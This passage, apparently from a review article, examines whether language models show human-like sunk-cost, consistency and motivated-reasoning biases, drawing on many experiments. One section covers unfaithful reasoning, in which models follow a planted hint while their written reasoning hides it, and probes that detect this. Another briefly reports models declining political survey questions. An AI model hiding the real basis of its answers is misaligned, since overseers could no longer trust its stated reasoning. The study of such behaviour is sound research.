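The paper's report of these trials contains an error. It gives the average share of money going to the consumer products division as 0.462 for the unequal pairs, 0.992 for the peers and 0.487 overall, but two groups of nearly equal size with those averages would average about 0.73 overall. The group figures are identical to the escalation rates, so they were probably copied into the wrong column. The counts of escalating pairs may well be correct, but we do not know how much money the peers gave to the failing division.

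Even if the counts are right, they do not show that past investment was the cause. Two copies of the same model may agree with each other, or stick to the answer one of them gave first. Every pair was responsible for a decision that had gone badly, so a control is needed in which peers discuss the same two divisions with no earlier investment. This would show how often they favour the weaker division anyway.

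The best-known result comes from the last experiment. In 2,000 trials, o4-mini played a finance executive who had championed one division for over twenty years. That division was declining while its rival gained ground. The executive's stock options depended on the declining division, their reputation and job were at risk, and they faced a divorce and a child's university fees. On average, o4-mini gave that division 68.95% of a $50 million budget, and it gave at least 60% in 97.45% of trials.

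Barkett and colleagues had no control group. They compared the allocation with an even split, but nothing suggests that the same model would have chosen an even split without the pressure. The stock options are a bigger problem, because someone whose wealth depends on a division has a financial reason to fund it, whatever the company has already spent there. The prompt also told the model to weigh the decision as a leader facing sunk costs and questions of identity, which is close to asking it to portray an executive who escalates commitment. A fairer test would remove the stock options or tie them to the other division, and vary only the history.

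The large number of trials also adds less evidence than it might seem to. The reported quartiles imply that at least half of the answers were either exactly 64.61% or exactly 83.60%. Running one prompt 2,000 times gives a very precise measure of how o4-mini responds to that prompt, but it gives little evidence about how the model responds to other prompts.

Barkett and colleagues conclude that escalation in language models depends on social and organisational context. That may be true, but their clearest result is that the models showed no human-like responsibility effect in the first experiment. The two experiments with strong escalation did not isolate the effect of earlier investment.

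### Refusing to invest

Bose's contamination study, which varied whether prompts named the experiment and whether they used invented content, also tested sunk costs. Bose measured how much more often OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B continued a project when the prompt mentioned earlier spending. The difference was exactly zero in nine of the twelve conditions and at most 1.9 percentage points in the others. Bose puts the human effect at about 35 points.

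Naming the experiment made no difference, although naming Asch's experiment had made the same model conform in most trials. This rules out the simplest contamination explanation, that a model acts out the human result of any famous experiment it recognises. The model may still have recognised the experiment and given the approved answer instead.

A simpler reason for caution is that Bose's prompts stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. With the answer given so plainly, a weak preference for continuing would be unlikely to change the decision. Still, Arkes and Blumer's students also knew that the rival plane was faster and cheaper, and most of them chose to continue. Bose tested only one model on this task, but cites other tests of eight models, all of which showed weak or negligible sunk-cost effects.

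Counting decisions can miss a tendency too weak to change them. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, studied Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that reads a written situation and returns a choice with probabilities instead of text. They gave it Arkes and Blumer's investment scenario and an edited version, with and without earlier spending. In all 2,000 responses, Jev chose not to invest.

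Earlier spending did raise Jev's probability of investing. In the original scenario, the average probability was 1.00% without earlier spending. With it, the probability was 7.12% when "No" was listed first and 5.92% when "Yes" was. In the edited scenario, it rose from 0.00% to 9.16% and 9.39%, in that order. Because Jev always selects the more probable option, an increase of 5 to 9 points from near zero could not change its answer.

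A sunk-cost effect would produce a shift in this direction, and the shift appeared in all four comparisons. It is not necessarily irrational, because a nearly finished project can have somewhat better prospects than a new one. It would also rarely matter in practice, unless software used the probabilities directly with a very low threshold. The study had only two scenarios, and Jev is not a conversational assistant, so the results do not show whether models like Claude or ChatGPT have similar hidden shifts. But they are a reason not to treat a perfect record of refusals as proof that past spending has no influence.

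The second task in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* offers a more sensitive measure, and most models differed from people on it. Participants work towards goals while receiving offers of different animals, and the researchers calculate the value of abandoning the current goal by searching through possible future moves. They then find each participant's indifference point, the value at which leaving and staying are equally likely. A participant with a high indifference point gives up a goal only for a large advantage. Where a model did match people, the researchers could not rule out that it had been trained on the human data, which was already public.

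There is little evidence about the internal causes. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found directions in the internal activity of Llama and Qwen models that were associated with biased answers. Steering against them reduced the bias score by 26–32%. But they grouped sunk costs with anchoring, status-quo bias and the neglect of base rates, and found the direction for this group using prompts that told the model whether to rely on earlier examples of similar situations. Relying on earlier examples has little to do with wasted money, so the result does not show that these models represent anything like a reluctance to write off a loss.

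### Search agents with a dead end behind them

Most of these tests only describe past spending in the prompt, so the model has done none of the work itself. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, instead filled agents' contexts with earlier work and measured whether the agents changed direction.

They built 200 small collections of fictional documents, each with a question. One question asks which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. The documents that lead to the answer identify a delegation to the event, then its leader, Dagny Hollman, and finally Cobalt Laboratories, which Hollman founded. Another series leads through the organising committee to Ilsa Kalvane and a firm called Meridian Analytics, but never to the answer. An agent could make 12 calls, each to search the collection or open a document. Because the names and facts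 are invented, it could not rely on memory.

Before an agent started, Xiao and Yu inserted up to ten searches and their results into its context, as if the agent had already made them. In the dead-end condition, these searches followed the wrong series of documents. In the neutral condition, the searches had the same format and almost the same length but returned only irrelevant documents. In a final message, the researchers told the agent to continue where it had left off and then answer. They counted the agent as having switched if at least one of its new searches returned mostly documents from the correct route.

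The neutral history separates the effect of a dead end from the effect of having a lot of text in the context. Let *p*₀ be the switching rate with no history, *p*N the rate after the neutral history, and *p*D the rate after ten dead-end steps. The total drop in switching is

*p*₀ − *p*D = (*p*₀ − *p*N) + (*p*N − *p*D)

For Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, the rate was 100% with no history, 87% with a long history but no dead end, and 23.5% with a long history that reached a dead end. Of the total drop of 76.5 percentage points, 13 came from having a long history at all and 63.5 from the dead end.

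The other models changed direction much more often. The last column of the table comes from a separate comparison, in which the researchers described the same earlier work either as the agent's own or as another assistant's:

| Model | Switched after neutral history | Switched after dead-end history | Switching after another's work minus switching after own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 93.3% | −1.5 points |
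| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | −0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92.0% | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 85.0% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 96.4% | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95.0% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 87% | 23.5% | −8.0 |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 82.6% | −3.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | −0.5 |

Every model in the table switched every time when there was no history. The dead end had a statistically significant effect on all of them except MiniMax M2.5. A tenth model, Claude Fable 5, has no switching rates because its safety filter blocked the invented tool histories. Its difference in the comparison of own and other work was +1.0 points.

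The content of the earlier work mattered, not just its length, but a reluctance to waste effort is only one possible reason. Unlike the neutral history, the dead-end history contains a lead, with names to look up and a candidate answer. An agent told to continue from where it left off might reasonably pursue that lead. It might also continue the pattern of searches already in its context, as the context explanation predicts. And an agent that accepted the candidate answer without searching again would count as not having switched, even though it had stopped working.

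If agents were reluctant to waste effort, we would expect them to switch less often as the effort increased. Qwen3-Next's switching rate had already fallen sharply after two dead-end steps, while the other models' rates fell less or not at all between zero and ten steps. Two searches are very little work, so Qwen3-Next was more likely responding to the lead than to the amount of work behind it.

Comparing own and other work is a version of the first section's test of whether an agent persists more with an approach it chose itself. On the self-justification account, it should switch more readily after another assistant's work, so the figures in the last column should be positive. No model showed a reliable difference, and for eight of the ten, the results were precise enough to rule out a difference of more than 5 points in either direction. Qwen3-Next had the largest estimated difference,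 but it was negative.

This is evidence against self-justification, with three caveats. Most models switched in over 90% of runs even after a dead end, so there may have been little room for ownership to change the result. The researchers also wrote the earlier work themselves, and in this comparison they gave it to the agent as a list of notes. Models can recognise their own output to some extent, so notes labelled as the agent's own may not have the same effect as work it did itself. Finally, someone who dislikes waste may be just as reluctant to abandon another person's work, so the comparison provides little evidence about that motive.

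In an exploratory version, Xiao and Yu had the agents run the searches themselves. They manipulated the results of the first five searches to favour the wrong route, then let the search tool work normally. Among agents that searched again after that, most models switched routes in about 78% to 99% of runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the exception, at 48.7%. Qwen3-Next, which had switched least often when given an invented history, switched in 24 of the 25 runs in which it searched again.

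However, those 25 runs were only 12.5% of Qwen3-Next's total. The rest ended before the model reached a normal search, so the 25 may have been unusual. This version also had no neutral comparison. Its results show that a strong effect of an invented history doesn't necessarily carry over to work the agent has done, but they don't rule out an effect of real work.

None of these experiments included a base model, so even a clear sunk-cost effect would not show whether it came from human text or from post-training. The swap experiment by Itzhak and colleagues in the previous section could have helped separate the two, but its models barely escalated their commitment.

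### Why long failed runs are weak evidence

Developers often see coding agents spend far more steps on tasks they fail than on tasks they solve, which looks like persisting with a failing approach. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, examined 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 software repair tasks. For every agent, failed runs were longer on average than successful ones, by 14.0% to 111.9%. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* had earlier found the same pattern in three agents.

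But task difficulty alone can make failed runs longer than successful ones. Suppose an agent always spends 20 steps on an easy task and 60 on a hard one. If it attempts 100 of each and solves 90 easy tasks and 30 hard ones, its successful runs average 30 steps and its failed runs average 55. The failed runs are 83% longer, even though the agent never spent extra steps because it was failing or had already put work in.

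To control for difficulty, Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not. Here the relationship reversed. Successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6, and successful runs were longer on 63% of the tasks. If failed runs were long mainly because agents kept going when they should have quit, we would expect failed runs to be longer in this comparison too.

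The reversal doesn't prove that persistence helps. Comparing agents on one task controls for the task but not for the agent, and better agents may take more steps because they read more code and run more tests. In this study, agents that spent a larger share of their steps checking their work tended to solve more tasks. Comparing several attempts by the same agent at the same task would control for both, but Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one run for each pairing of agent and task.

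Individual runs can still look a lot like escalation. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* describes an agent called Prometheus that settled on the wrong explanation for a bug in a mathematics library. When its changes caused new errors, it added more code to fix them, and it never reconsidered the explanation, even after several rounds of reasoning about the failure. The transcript is consistent with the agent being attached to the work it had done, but also with it simply having no better idea.

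Agents also make the opposite mistake of abandoning a correct solution. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined twelve tasks that needed only a small change but that no agent solved. On one of them, the best agent found the correct fix partway through and then abandoned it.

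## Sticking to earlier answers, positions and goals

People also stick to things they have invested nothing in. Someone who guesses at a quiz question may go on to defend the guess, and someone who agrees to argue for a policy may come to like it. Psychologists call these commitment or consistency effects. Having taken a position makes a person more likely to keep it, or to bring other opinions into line with it. Unlike the sunk-cost effect, which depends on money, time or effort that the person is reluctant to write off, a consistency effect needs only the earlier choice.

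Researchers have looked for consistency effects in models' answers, opinions and goals. A model's earlier choices usually stay in its context, so it may repeat an answer just because the answer is there. This is a serious alternative explanation in all of these experiments.

### Seeing its own answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. They calculated the model's confidence in each option from the probabilities it assigned to the two. They then repeated the question with advice that supposedly came from another language model and asked for a final answer.

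The second prompt either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also included advice from a fictional adviser, which agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank. The adviser's stated accuracy ranged from 50% (chance) to 100%. This gave 36 combinations, with 2,000 questions in each. Nobody could run this experiment on people, because they would remember their first answer.

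Gemma changed its first answer in 32.5% of trials when that answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. With blank advice, it never changed a visible answer. With disagreeing advice, it changed 85.0% of hidden answers and 39.2% of visible ones. Showing Gemma its answer also raised its confidence in that answer by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, a tendency to favour an option because one has already chosen it. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview had the same bias.

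Chance explains part of the gap. Models pick their answers partly at random, so a model that picks one of two options 90% of the time will give different answers 18% of the time when asked twice (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), even if its preferences haven't changed. The reported averages imply that Gemma changed about 12% of hidden answers when the advice was blank. But chance cannot explain why visible answers were kept so much more often than hidden ones when the advice disagreed, or why confidence rose.

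The calculation explanation doesn't work well either. A person who has forgotten why they chose an answer can reasonably treat the choice as evidence that they had a reason. But Gemma gave its first answer without writing out any reasoning, and its second prompt included the full question, so seeing the first answer added no information.

### The same answer from another model

Kumaran and colleagues tested several versions of the context explanation. To check for simple copying, they asked the model which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed the planted wrong answers 74.5% of the time and its real answers 8.8% of the time, so it was not simply copying. This is a weak test of subtler influences, though, because a visible answer could still affect the model's choice on a hard question about latitude.

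Another possible explanation was that text in the context outweighs knowledge stored in the model. To test this, the researchers invented cities and put 400 city–latitude pairs in the prompt, so that both the facts and the earlier answer were in the context. The bias remained. The model changed its answer in 33.2% of trials when the earlier answer was hidden and in 17.2% when it was visible.

In the most informative control, the researchers told the model that the first answer came from a different language model of similar size. The change rate was then 31.3% with the answer hidden and 33.2% with it visible, so the bias had disappeared. If the model were simply repeating whatever answer was in its context, the attribution should not have mattered.

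Kumaran and colleagues see this as a drive for self-consistency. Another explanation, which relies less on motivation, is that speakers in human text usually agree with their own earlier statements and much less reliably with other people's. A model that learned this pattern in training would keep whatever answer the context labelled as its own, even without a drive to be consistent. The pattern could come from human text or from the conversations used in post-training, and testing a base model would help to tell which. The prompt may also contribute, since telling a model that it can change its original answer makes keeping that answer the default.

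This result is hard to reconcile with Xiao and Yu's search experiment, in which agents were no more attached to their own earlier work than to another assistant's. Perhaps the results differ because an answer is a claim that a speaker can later contradict, and an unfinished search isn't. The experiments also used different models, and most of Xiao and Yu's had little room to show an effect of ownership.

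### Opposing and supporting advice

The same study found an error in the opposite direction. Let *p* be the model's confidence in its first answer and *a* the adviser's accuracy. If the adviser disagrees, an ideal reasoner's confidence in the first answer becomes

*p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a*]

If a reasoner's confidence in its answer is 0.8 and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall to 0.63, so it should keep the answer. When the first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. In this example, that would take confidence down to 0.37, and the model would switch. Supporting advice raised confidence by nearly the right amount, 1.095 times the ideal. Gemma even gave weight to worthless advice from an adviser with 50% accuracy. When that adviser disagreed with a hidden answer, the model switched more often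 than not unless its confidence was above about 0.77.

Even when the first answer was visible, disagreeing advice had twice the effect it should have had, after the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing that answer. The boost and the overreaction to disagreement partly cancelled out. After disagreeing advice, Gemma's final confidence was on average 0.30 too low when its first answer was hidden, but only 0.09 too high when it was visible.

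Kumaran and colleagues compared the models with an ideal reasoner and did not test people. The human research they cite describes a confirmation bias, in which people favour information that supports a choice they have made. Gemma gave too much weight to information that opposed its answer, so only its tendency to stick to its own answer resembles the human pattern. The researchers suggest that training on human ratings may have made models too deferential. This fits Gupta and colleagues' finding that in two of three model families, misleading cues swayed the assistant far more than its base model. However, nobody has run the latitude experiment on models with and without training on human ratings.

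Some models also give up a position more easily than others. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) reports that the level of peer pressure needed to change a model's opinion was above 70% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 40–50% for GPT-4o-mini. In both models, the kinds of commitment that best protected a "yes" differed from those that best protected a "no". *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) challenged four models on 12 health-science claims, varying the authority of the source and the quality of the evidence. The models differed substantially in how far they gave way, but none moved much on claims that were clearly false.

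### Essays about Vladimir Putin

In induced compliance, a classic psychology experiment, people write an essay for a position they oppose and then report their own view. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) adapted it for GPT-4o in *Kernels of Selfhood*. The model wrote a positive or negative essay about Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about the normal distribution. The researchers then announced an unrelated task, told the model to ignore the essay and give its true view, and asked it to rate Putin on four seven-point scales.

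In a first study of 150 conversations, the ratings moved in the direction of the essay. A second study of 900 conversations also varied whether GPT-4o was given a choice. In half, the researchers ordered it to write a particular essay. In the other half, they said it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful, because they already had more of the other. Experimenters use this wording with people to get the essay they want while leaving the writer feeling responsible for it.

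The table gives the shift from the matching control group as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups.

| Essay | Shift after an order | Shift after an offer of choice |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2.01 | 2.75 |
| Negative | 1.37 | 1.83 |

Offering a choice increased the shift in both directions. Comparing chosen with ordered essays gives a *d* of 0.98 for positive essays and 0.25 for negative ones. Lehr and colleagues argue that the second figure is too low, because offering a choice made GPT-4o slightly more favourable to Putin whichever essay it wrote. They also had Claude 3.5 rate the 600 essays about Putin, in case GPT-4o had written more persuasive ones when it had a choice. Adjusting for those ratings barely changed the result.

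Comparing the size of these effects with human ones is misleading, though Lehr and colleagues emphasise that the model's are much larger. The spread in a human experiment comes from people with different opinions, whereas here it comes from a single model answering the same questions repeatedly, and such answers tend to vary less. A modest change in the rating can therefore give a very large *d*.

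### Dissonance, self-perception and context

Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance holds that people feel discomfort when their actions conflict with their attitudes, and can relieve it by changing the attitude. Choice matters because someone ordered to write an essay they disagree with can blame the order. Daryl Bem's self-perception theory doesn't require discomfort. It holds that people infer their attitudes from their actions, as an observer would. According to *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect*, researchers now tend to apply self-perception to vague attitudes and dissonance to clear contradictions.

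Self-perception fits GPT-4o better. The researchers compared groups instead of measuring the model's view before the essay, so they did not establish that either essay contradicted that view, and it is especially doubtful that the negative one did. Self-perception also requires only an inference from behaviour, which a text predictor could make without feelings.

Lehr and colleagues accept that context explains part of the shift. A positive essay in the context makes later positive text more likely, and GPT-4o's ratings moved a long way even when it had no choice about which essay to write. But they argue that context should have the same effect whether or not the model chose the essay, so the extra shift when it did choose must come from something like a human drive for consistency.

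The argument has a gap, because the offer of choice is also part of the context and changes what the essay suggests about its writer. Suppose a writer is equally likely to be an admirer or a critic of Putin. If both would write a positive essay when ordered to, the essay is no evidence of which one wrote it. If admirers would freely write one 90% of the time and critics 30% of the time, a freely written essay raises the chance that the writer is an admirer from 50% to 75%. A model that predicts how this writer would rate Putin should therefore give a higher rating after a free choice than after an order. This is Bem's inference, applied to a character in a text. It doesn't explain the large shift after an order, which probably comes from the essay's tone or arguments carrying over.

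Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) make a related objection in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They argue that everything that affects a model's output, including any psychological effect, works through its context, so an explanation based on context does not rule out a psychological one. They repeated the first Putin study three times, with either the model writing the essay or the user supplying it, and ratings shifted with the essay in every version. GPT-4o's attitude therefore changes even when the user supplies the essay and the model has done nothing that could cause dissonance.

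That is strong evidence against dissonance as the explanation of the basic shift. But Cummins and colleagues varied authorship but not choice, so their experiments don't explain the extra effect of choice. Cummins and colleagues also go too far in denying that a model meaningfully distinguishes its own text from the user's. Chat formatting marks who wrote what, and in the latitude experiment, whether a bias appeared depended on who the answer was attributed to. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) answer that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, not that it is sentient, and offer new data against the critics' evidence.

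The human effect that GPT-4o supposedly mimics is in doubt. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran the experiment with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories. Most of the students wrote about raising tuition fees. Compared with students who wrote a neutral essay, those who argued against their own view shifted towards the position they argued for. But students who had a choice about writing the essay did not shift significantly more than students who had none. Earlier studies found large effects, often with only about 20 people in each group. The study that Vaidis and colleagues adapted had 10 per group and found an effect of *d* = 2.40.

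GPT-4o therefore matches the textbook account of choice better than it matches these students, which raises a concern about contamination. Psychology texts describe the choice effect at length, and Lehr and colleagues used the standard wording, so the model may have produced the result that usually follows such a prompt. An unfamiliar cover story would be a better test. Another would let the model affirm an important personal value before the rating, a step that reduced or removed the shift in many human studies.

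Language models playing participants also don't always show attitude change. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) describes simulated people whose decisions followed explicit rules based on dissonance, self-consistency or self-perception. A minimal version without those rules showed no attitude change in any condition. If models had learned a general habit of adjusting attitudes to match behaviour from human text, the minimal version should have shown it, though an ordinary assistant may behave differently from a simulated participant.

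### Staying with a chosen goal

People can also keep pursuing a goal after it stops being worthwhile. The second task in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* is a fishing game in which the player chooses crab, octopus or fish and tries to fill a net with that animal. Each turn, the game offers a different amount of each animal. Taking the same animal again adds to the net, while switching empties it and starts a new one. A full net earns a point. These amounts drift and sometimes jump, so abandoning a partly filled net is often the better move.

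The indifference point, introduced in the previous section, would be zero for a perfect player. A positive value means persisting too long, and a negative value means leaving too early.

| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled | Took the best offer when leaving a worse goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
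| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is missing because it almost never switched. It left its first goal in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each. This is roughly the reverse of goal drift, the gradual loss of an assigned goal. Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to people on all three measures. Qwen3 32B persisted about as much as people but made worse choices when it left, so a model with a similar indifference point doesn't necessarily make decisions the same way.

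The four general-purpose models all persisted too long, as people do, and the inheritance explanation predicts this. But their persistence ranged from slightly less than people's to almost complete fixation. Centaur, which its developers had trained further on data from psychology experiments, switched too early. However, it often gave invalid answers, so its early switching may have been closer to noise than to a preference for change.

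The game also does not fully separate commitment to a goal from sunk costs. A partly filled net is useful progress, which the indifference point takes into account. Persistence past that point could come from having chosen the animal or from the work already put into the net.

Context could produce the same excess, because the models played in text with their earlier choices in the prompt, and continuing that pattern would look like commitment. In the main task, players choose which potions to learn to make. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B picked the same potion as on the previous trial 93–94% of the time, compared with 54% for people. Showing the models only 12, 24, 48 or 120 of the 188 trials made little difference to their choice of goals. This rules out a long history as the cause, but even 12 trials are enough to give a model a pattern to continue.

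Models probably repeat their choices in the potion game for different reasons. GPT-5 made its chosen potion correctly 87% of the time, so it may have found a potion it could make easily and kept making it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded only 7% of the time, and its favourite potion was always the first on the list, which suggests a preference for that position more than loyalty to a goal. A position preference cannot explain its behaviour in the fishing game, where the order of the offers changed at random. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced Qwen3 32B's repetition in the potion game from 94% to 69%, but GPT-5's rose from 93% to 98%.

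A better test would replace the history with a summary, as with the failed bug fixes in the first section. The summary would include the current state of the net and whether the model or another player had picked the animal. If the model still persisted, and did so more when it was told it had picked the animal itself, that would suggest commitment to its own choice.

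## Motivated reasoning towards a wanted conclusion

In motivated reasoning, people argue towards something they would like to be true, even if they have never said it before, unlike in a consistency effect, which keeps them attached to what they have already said. The usual definition goes back to a 1990 article by the psychologist Ziva Kunda. As Pate, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Kunda distinguished reasoning that aims at an accurate conclusion, whatever it turns out to be, from reasoning that aims at a particular one. This section uses the term for the second kind, as do Howe and Carroll (2025) in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*. They describe its typical signs as emphasising what supports the desired outcome and playing down what counts against it.

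Two people can disagree after reading the same evidence without either of them engaging in motivated reasoning. Suppose a study's result is three times as likely if a policy works as if it doesn't, so a fair reader should triple the odds that it works. A supporter who started at 4 to 1 in favour ends at 12 to 1. An opponent who started at 4 to 1 against ends at 4 to 3 against. They still disagree, but they gave the study the same weight. The opponent would be engaging in motivated reasoning if they dismissed the study because of its small sample but would have accepted an equally small study with a welcome result. A good experiment therefore keeps the evidence fixed, changes which conclusion is welcome, and checks whether the subject gives the evidence more or less weight.

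### Error, flattery and misreported reasons

Suppose an assistant reads a survey that finds serious faults in a house and still advises the user to buy it. It may have misread the repair costs, a mistake that could just as easily have made the house look worse. It may be flattering a user who loves the house, in which case its advice should change if the user says they hate it. Or it may have excused every fault in the survey because it was working towards the conclusion that the user should buy. These causes can also combine, since a model that aims to please the user may weigh the survey unfairly to do so.

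Written reasoning can also misreport how a model reached its answer, which researchers call unfaithful reasoning. For example, a model might recommend the house because the prompt said an expert had recommended it, but write only about the garden. Howe and Carroll argue that faithfulness and motivation are independent. If a model weighs the survey unfairly and accurately reports doing so, its reasoning is faithful but still motivated, so showing that reasoning is faithful would not show that it is impartial. Reasoning can also be unfaithful without being slanted, as when a model settles on an answer in some other way and then writes a balanced argument.

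Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, use "motivated reasoning" to describe a model following a hint and then justifying its answer without mentioning the hint. They gave three small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's suggestion, a label in the formatting of the question, or an answer that the model had supposedly already given. They counted a response as motivated if the model switched to the hinted option.

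They then trained probes, which make predictions from a model's internal activity, on responses that never mentioned the hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, a probe could partly predict whether it would switch. Given one response that switched and one that didn't, the probe scored the one that switched higher about 65–82% of the time, depending on the model and test, compared with 50% for guessing. By the end of the reasoning, probes were better at identifying answers that depended on the hint than GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, was after reading everything the model had written.

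In one test with Qwen, another probe tried to identify the hinted option from different points in the reasoning. Its accuracy was 99% at the start, close to the 25% chance level in the middle, and 95% near the end. The hint seems to have become important again as the model approached its answer, but the text never mentioned it, so even a more careful reader may not detect its influence.

But these results provide little evidence about whether the models wanted a particular conclusion. Mirtaheri and Belkin did not establish that any model preferred the hinted option for its own sake, and it is sensible to take an expert's suggestion into account. The most effective hint was the model's supposed earlier answer, and following that hint looks more like the consistency effects in the previous section. With that hint, the prompt also asked the model to explain its reasoning, which encourages the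 model to defend that answer. The probes may also have partly detected uncertainty, because a model that is unsure of its answer is more likely to change it. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the features their probes use cause the switch.

### Four political experiments on ten models

Pate and colleagues tested whether cues that produce motivated reasoning in people also produce it in models. They repeated four political experiments that were published between 2013 and 2016 and had a total of 8,558 human participants. They tested ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and Qwen, including GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They call these "base LLMs", meaning models without an assigned persona.

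| Study | Policies | Cue towards a particular conclusion | Result in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 2007 US energy law | Participants would have to justify their party affiliation | They agreed more with their party |
| 2 | Fracking and carbon nanotubes | Politicised claims cast doubt on the science | Support fell, but warnings and corrections helped restore it |
| 3 | Oil drilling and an immigration bill | The parties were sharply divided | They sided with their party and rated its arguments as stronger |
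| 4 | Tax cuts and an education bill | The parties were divided, or the policy affected participants personally | Party endorsements, polarisation and personal importance influenced support and argument ratings |

Each study had between 12 and 26 conditions. Pate and colleagues requested 3,574 responses from each model, using the original information and questions. They then compared the models with people using Kendall's tau, which measures whether two sets of results put the conditions in the same order. If *C* pairs of conditions are in the same order in both sets and *D* pairs are in opposite orders, with no ties,

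τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

A tau of 1 means the model and people rank the conditions in the same order, and −1 means their orders are reversed. The first study had 15 conditions, which make 105 pairs. A model that ordered 80 pairs as people did and 25 the other way would have a tau of 0.52.

The correlation between a model's support for policies and people's ranged from −0.258, for GPT-4o mini in the third study, to 0.529, for the same model in the first. Only 22 of the 40 combinations of model and study had enough answers to compare, and only three of those showed a statistically significant positive correlation. Pate and colleagues also checked whether each condition raised support, lowered it or left it unchanged relative to a control. In the third study, the models matched the human result in 17–54% of conditions.

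The models were no better at reproducing people's ratings of arguments. In the third study, most models correlated moderately with people in how much stronger they rated the arguments for a policy than those against it. In the fourth, the correlations ranged from −0.079 to 0.18, and none was significant.

Many answers were missing because models declined to give an opinion, and these refusals were not random. In the first study, Claude 3 Haiku declined only when the prompt said it would have to justify its party affiliation. Claude Haiku 4.5 left so many questions unanswered that it was excluded from the comparison of support in all four studies. The data are therefore thinnest for political requests that models treated as inappropriate, which could include the conditions most likely to reveal motivated reasoning.

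Asking five of the models to give reasons produced more answers, but the answers did not follow a human pattern. Giving reasons often brought a model's opinions closer to its argument ratings. For GPT-4o mini, the correlation between the two rose from 0.526 to 0.79 in the third study and from 0.388 to 0.652 in the fourth. Pate and colleagues suggest that writing out reasons helped the models use the arguments. However, the models stated their support before rating the arguments, so they might also have adjusted their ratings to fit the opinions they had just given, and asking for the ratings first would be a better test.

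These results are evidence against a simple form of inheritance, in which a model given a familiar political cue responds as people in its training text would. Contamination is unlikely to explain why the models differed from people, because a model that recognised these studies and copied their results would have matched people better.

But the experiments gave the models little reason to want either conclusion. The human participants already belonged to a party or leaned towards one, and asking them to justify their affiliation made their loyalty more prominent. An assistant without a persona has no party affiliation to justify. Where the original studies separated people by party, Pate and colleagues compared the models with Democrats, because other research finds that models lean left. However, giving left-leaning answers to survey questions is not the same as being loyal to the Democratic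 Party.

Matching the human results also requires more than motivated reasoning. Tau depends on every difference between conditions, including the topic and the strength of the arguments, so a model could favour one side and still order the conditions differently from people. In the second study, the models supported the technologies almost unanimously in every condition, which left little variation to correlate. When Pate and colleagues repeated that study with personas that had a party, ideology, income and other traits, the answers changed, but every correlation with the human results was still below 0.24 and not significant.

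### Giving the model a side

Other researchers assign a model an identity and check whether it then judges the same material differently. The clearest result comes from Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*. They had models answer a political questionnaire as each of 200,000 invented people, and selected the personas with the most extreme results. The models then used these personas to judge 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups, all of which the dataset's creators had labelled hateful. The table shows how often economically left-wing and right-wing personas agreed with that label for two of the seven groups.

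| Model | Target of the posts | Left-wing personas | Right-wing personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Left-wingers | 60.5% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Right-wingers | 56.6% | 42.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Left-wingers | 48.4% | 35.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Right-wingers | 44.1% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Left-wingers | 61.2% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% |

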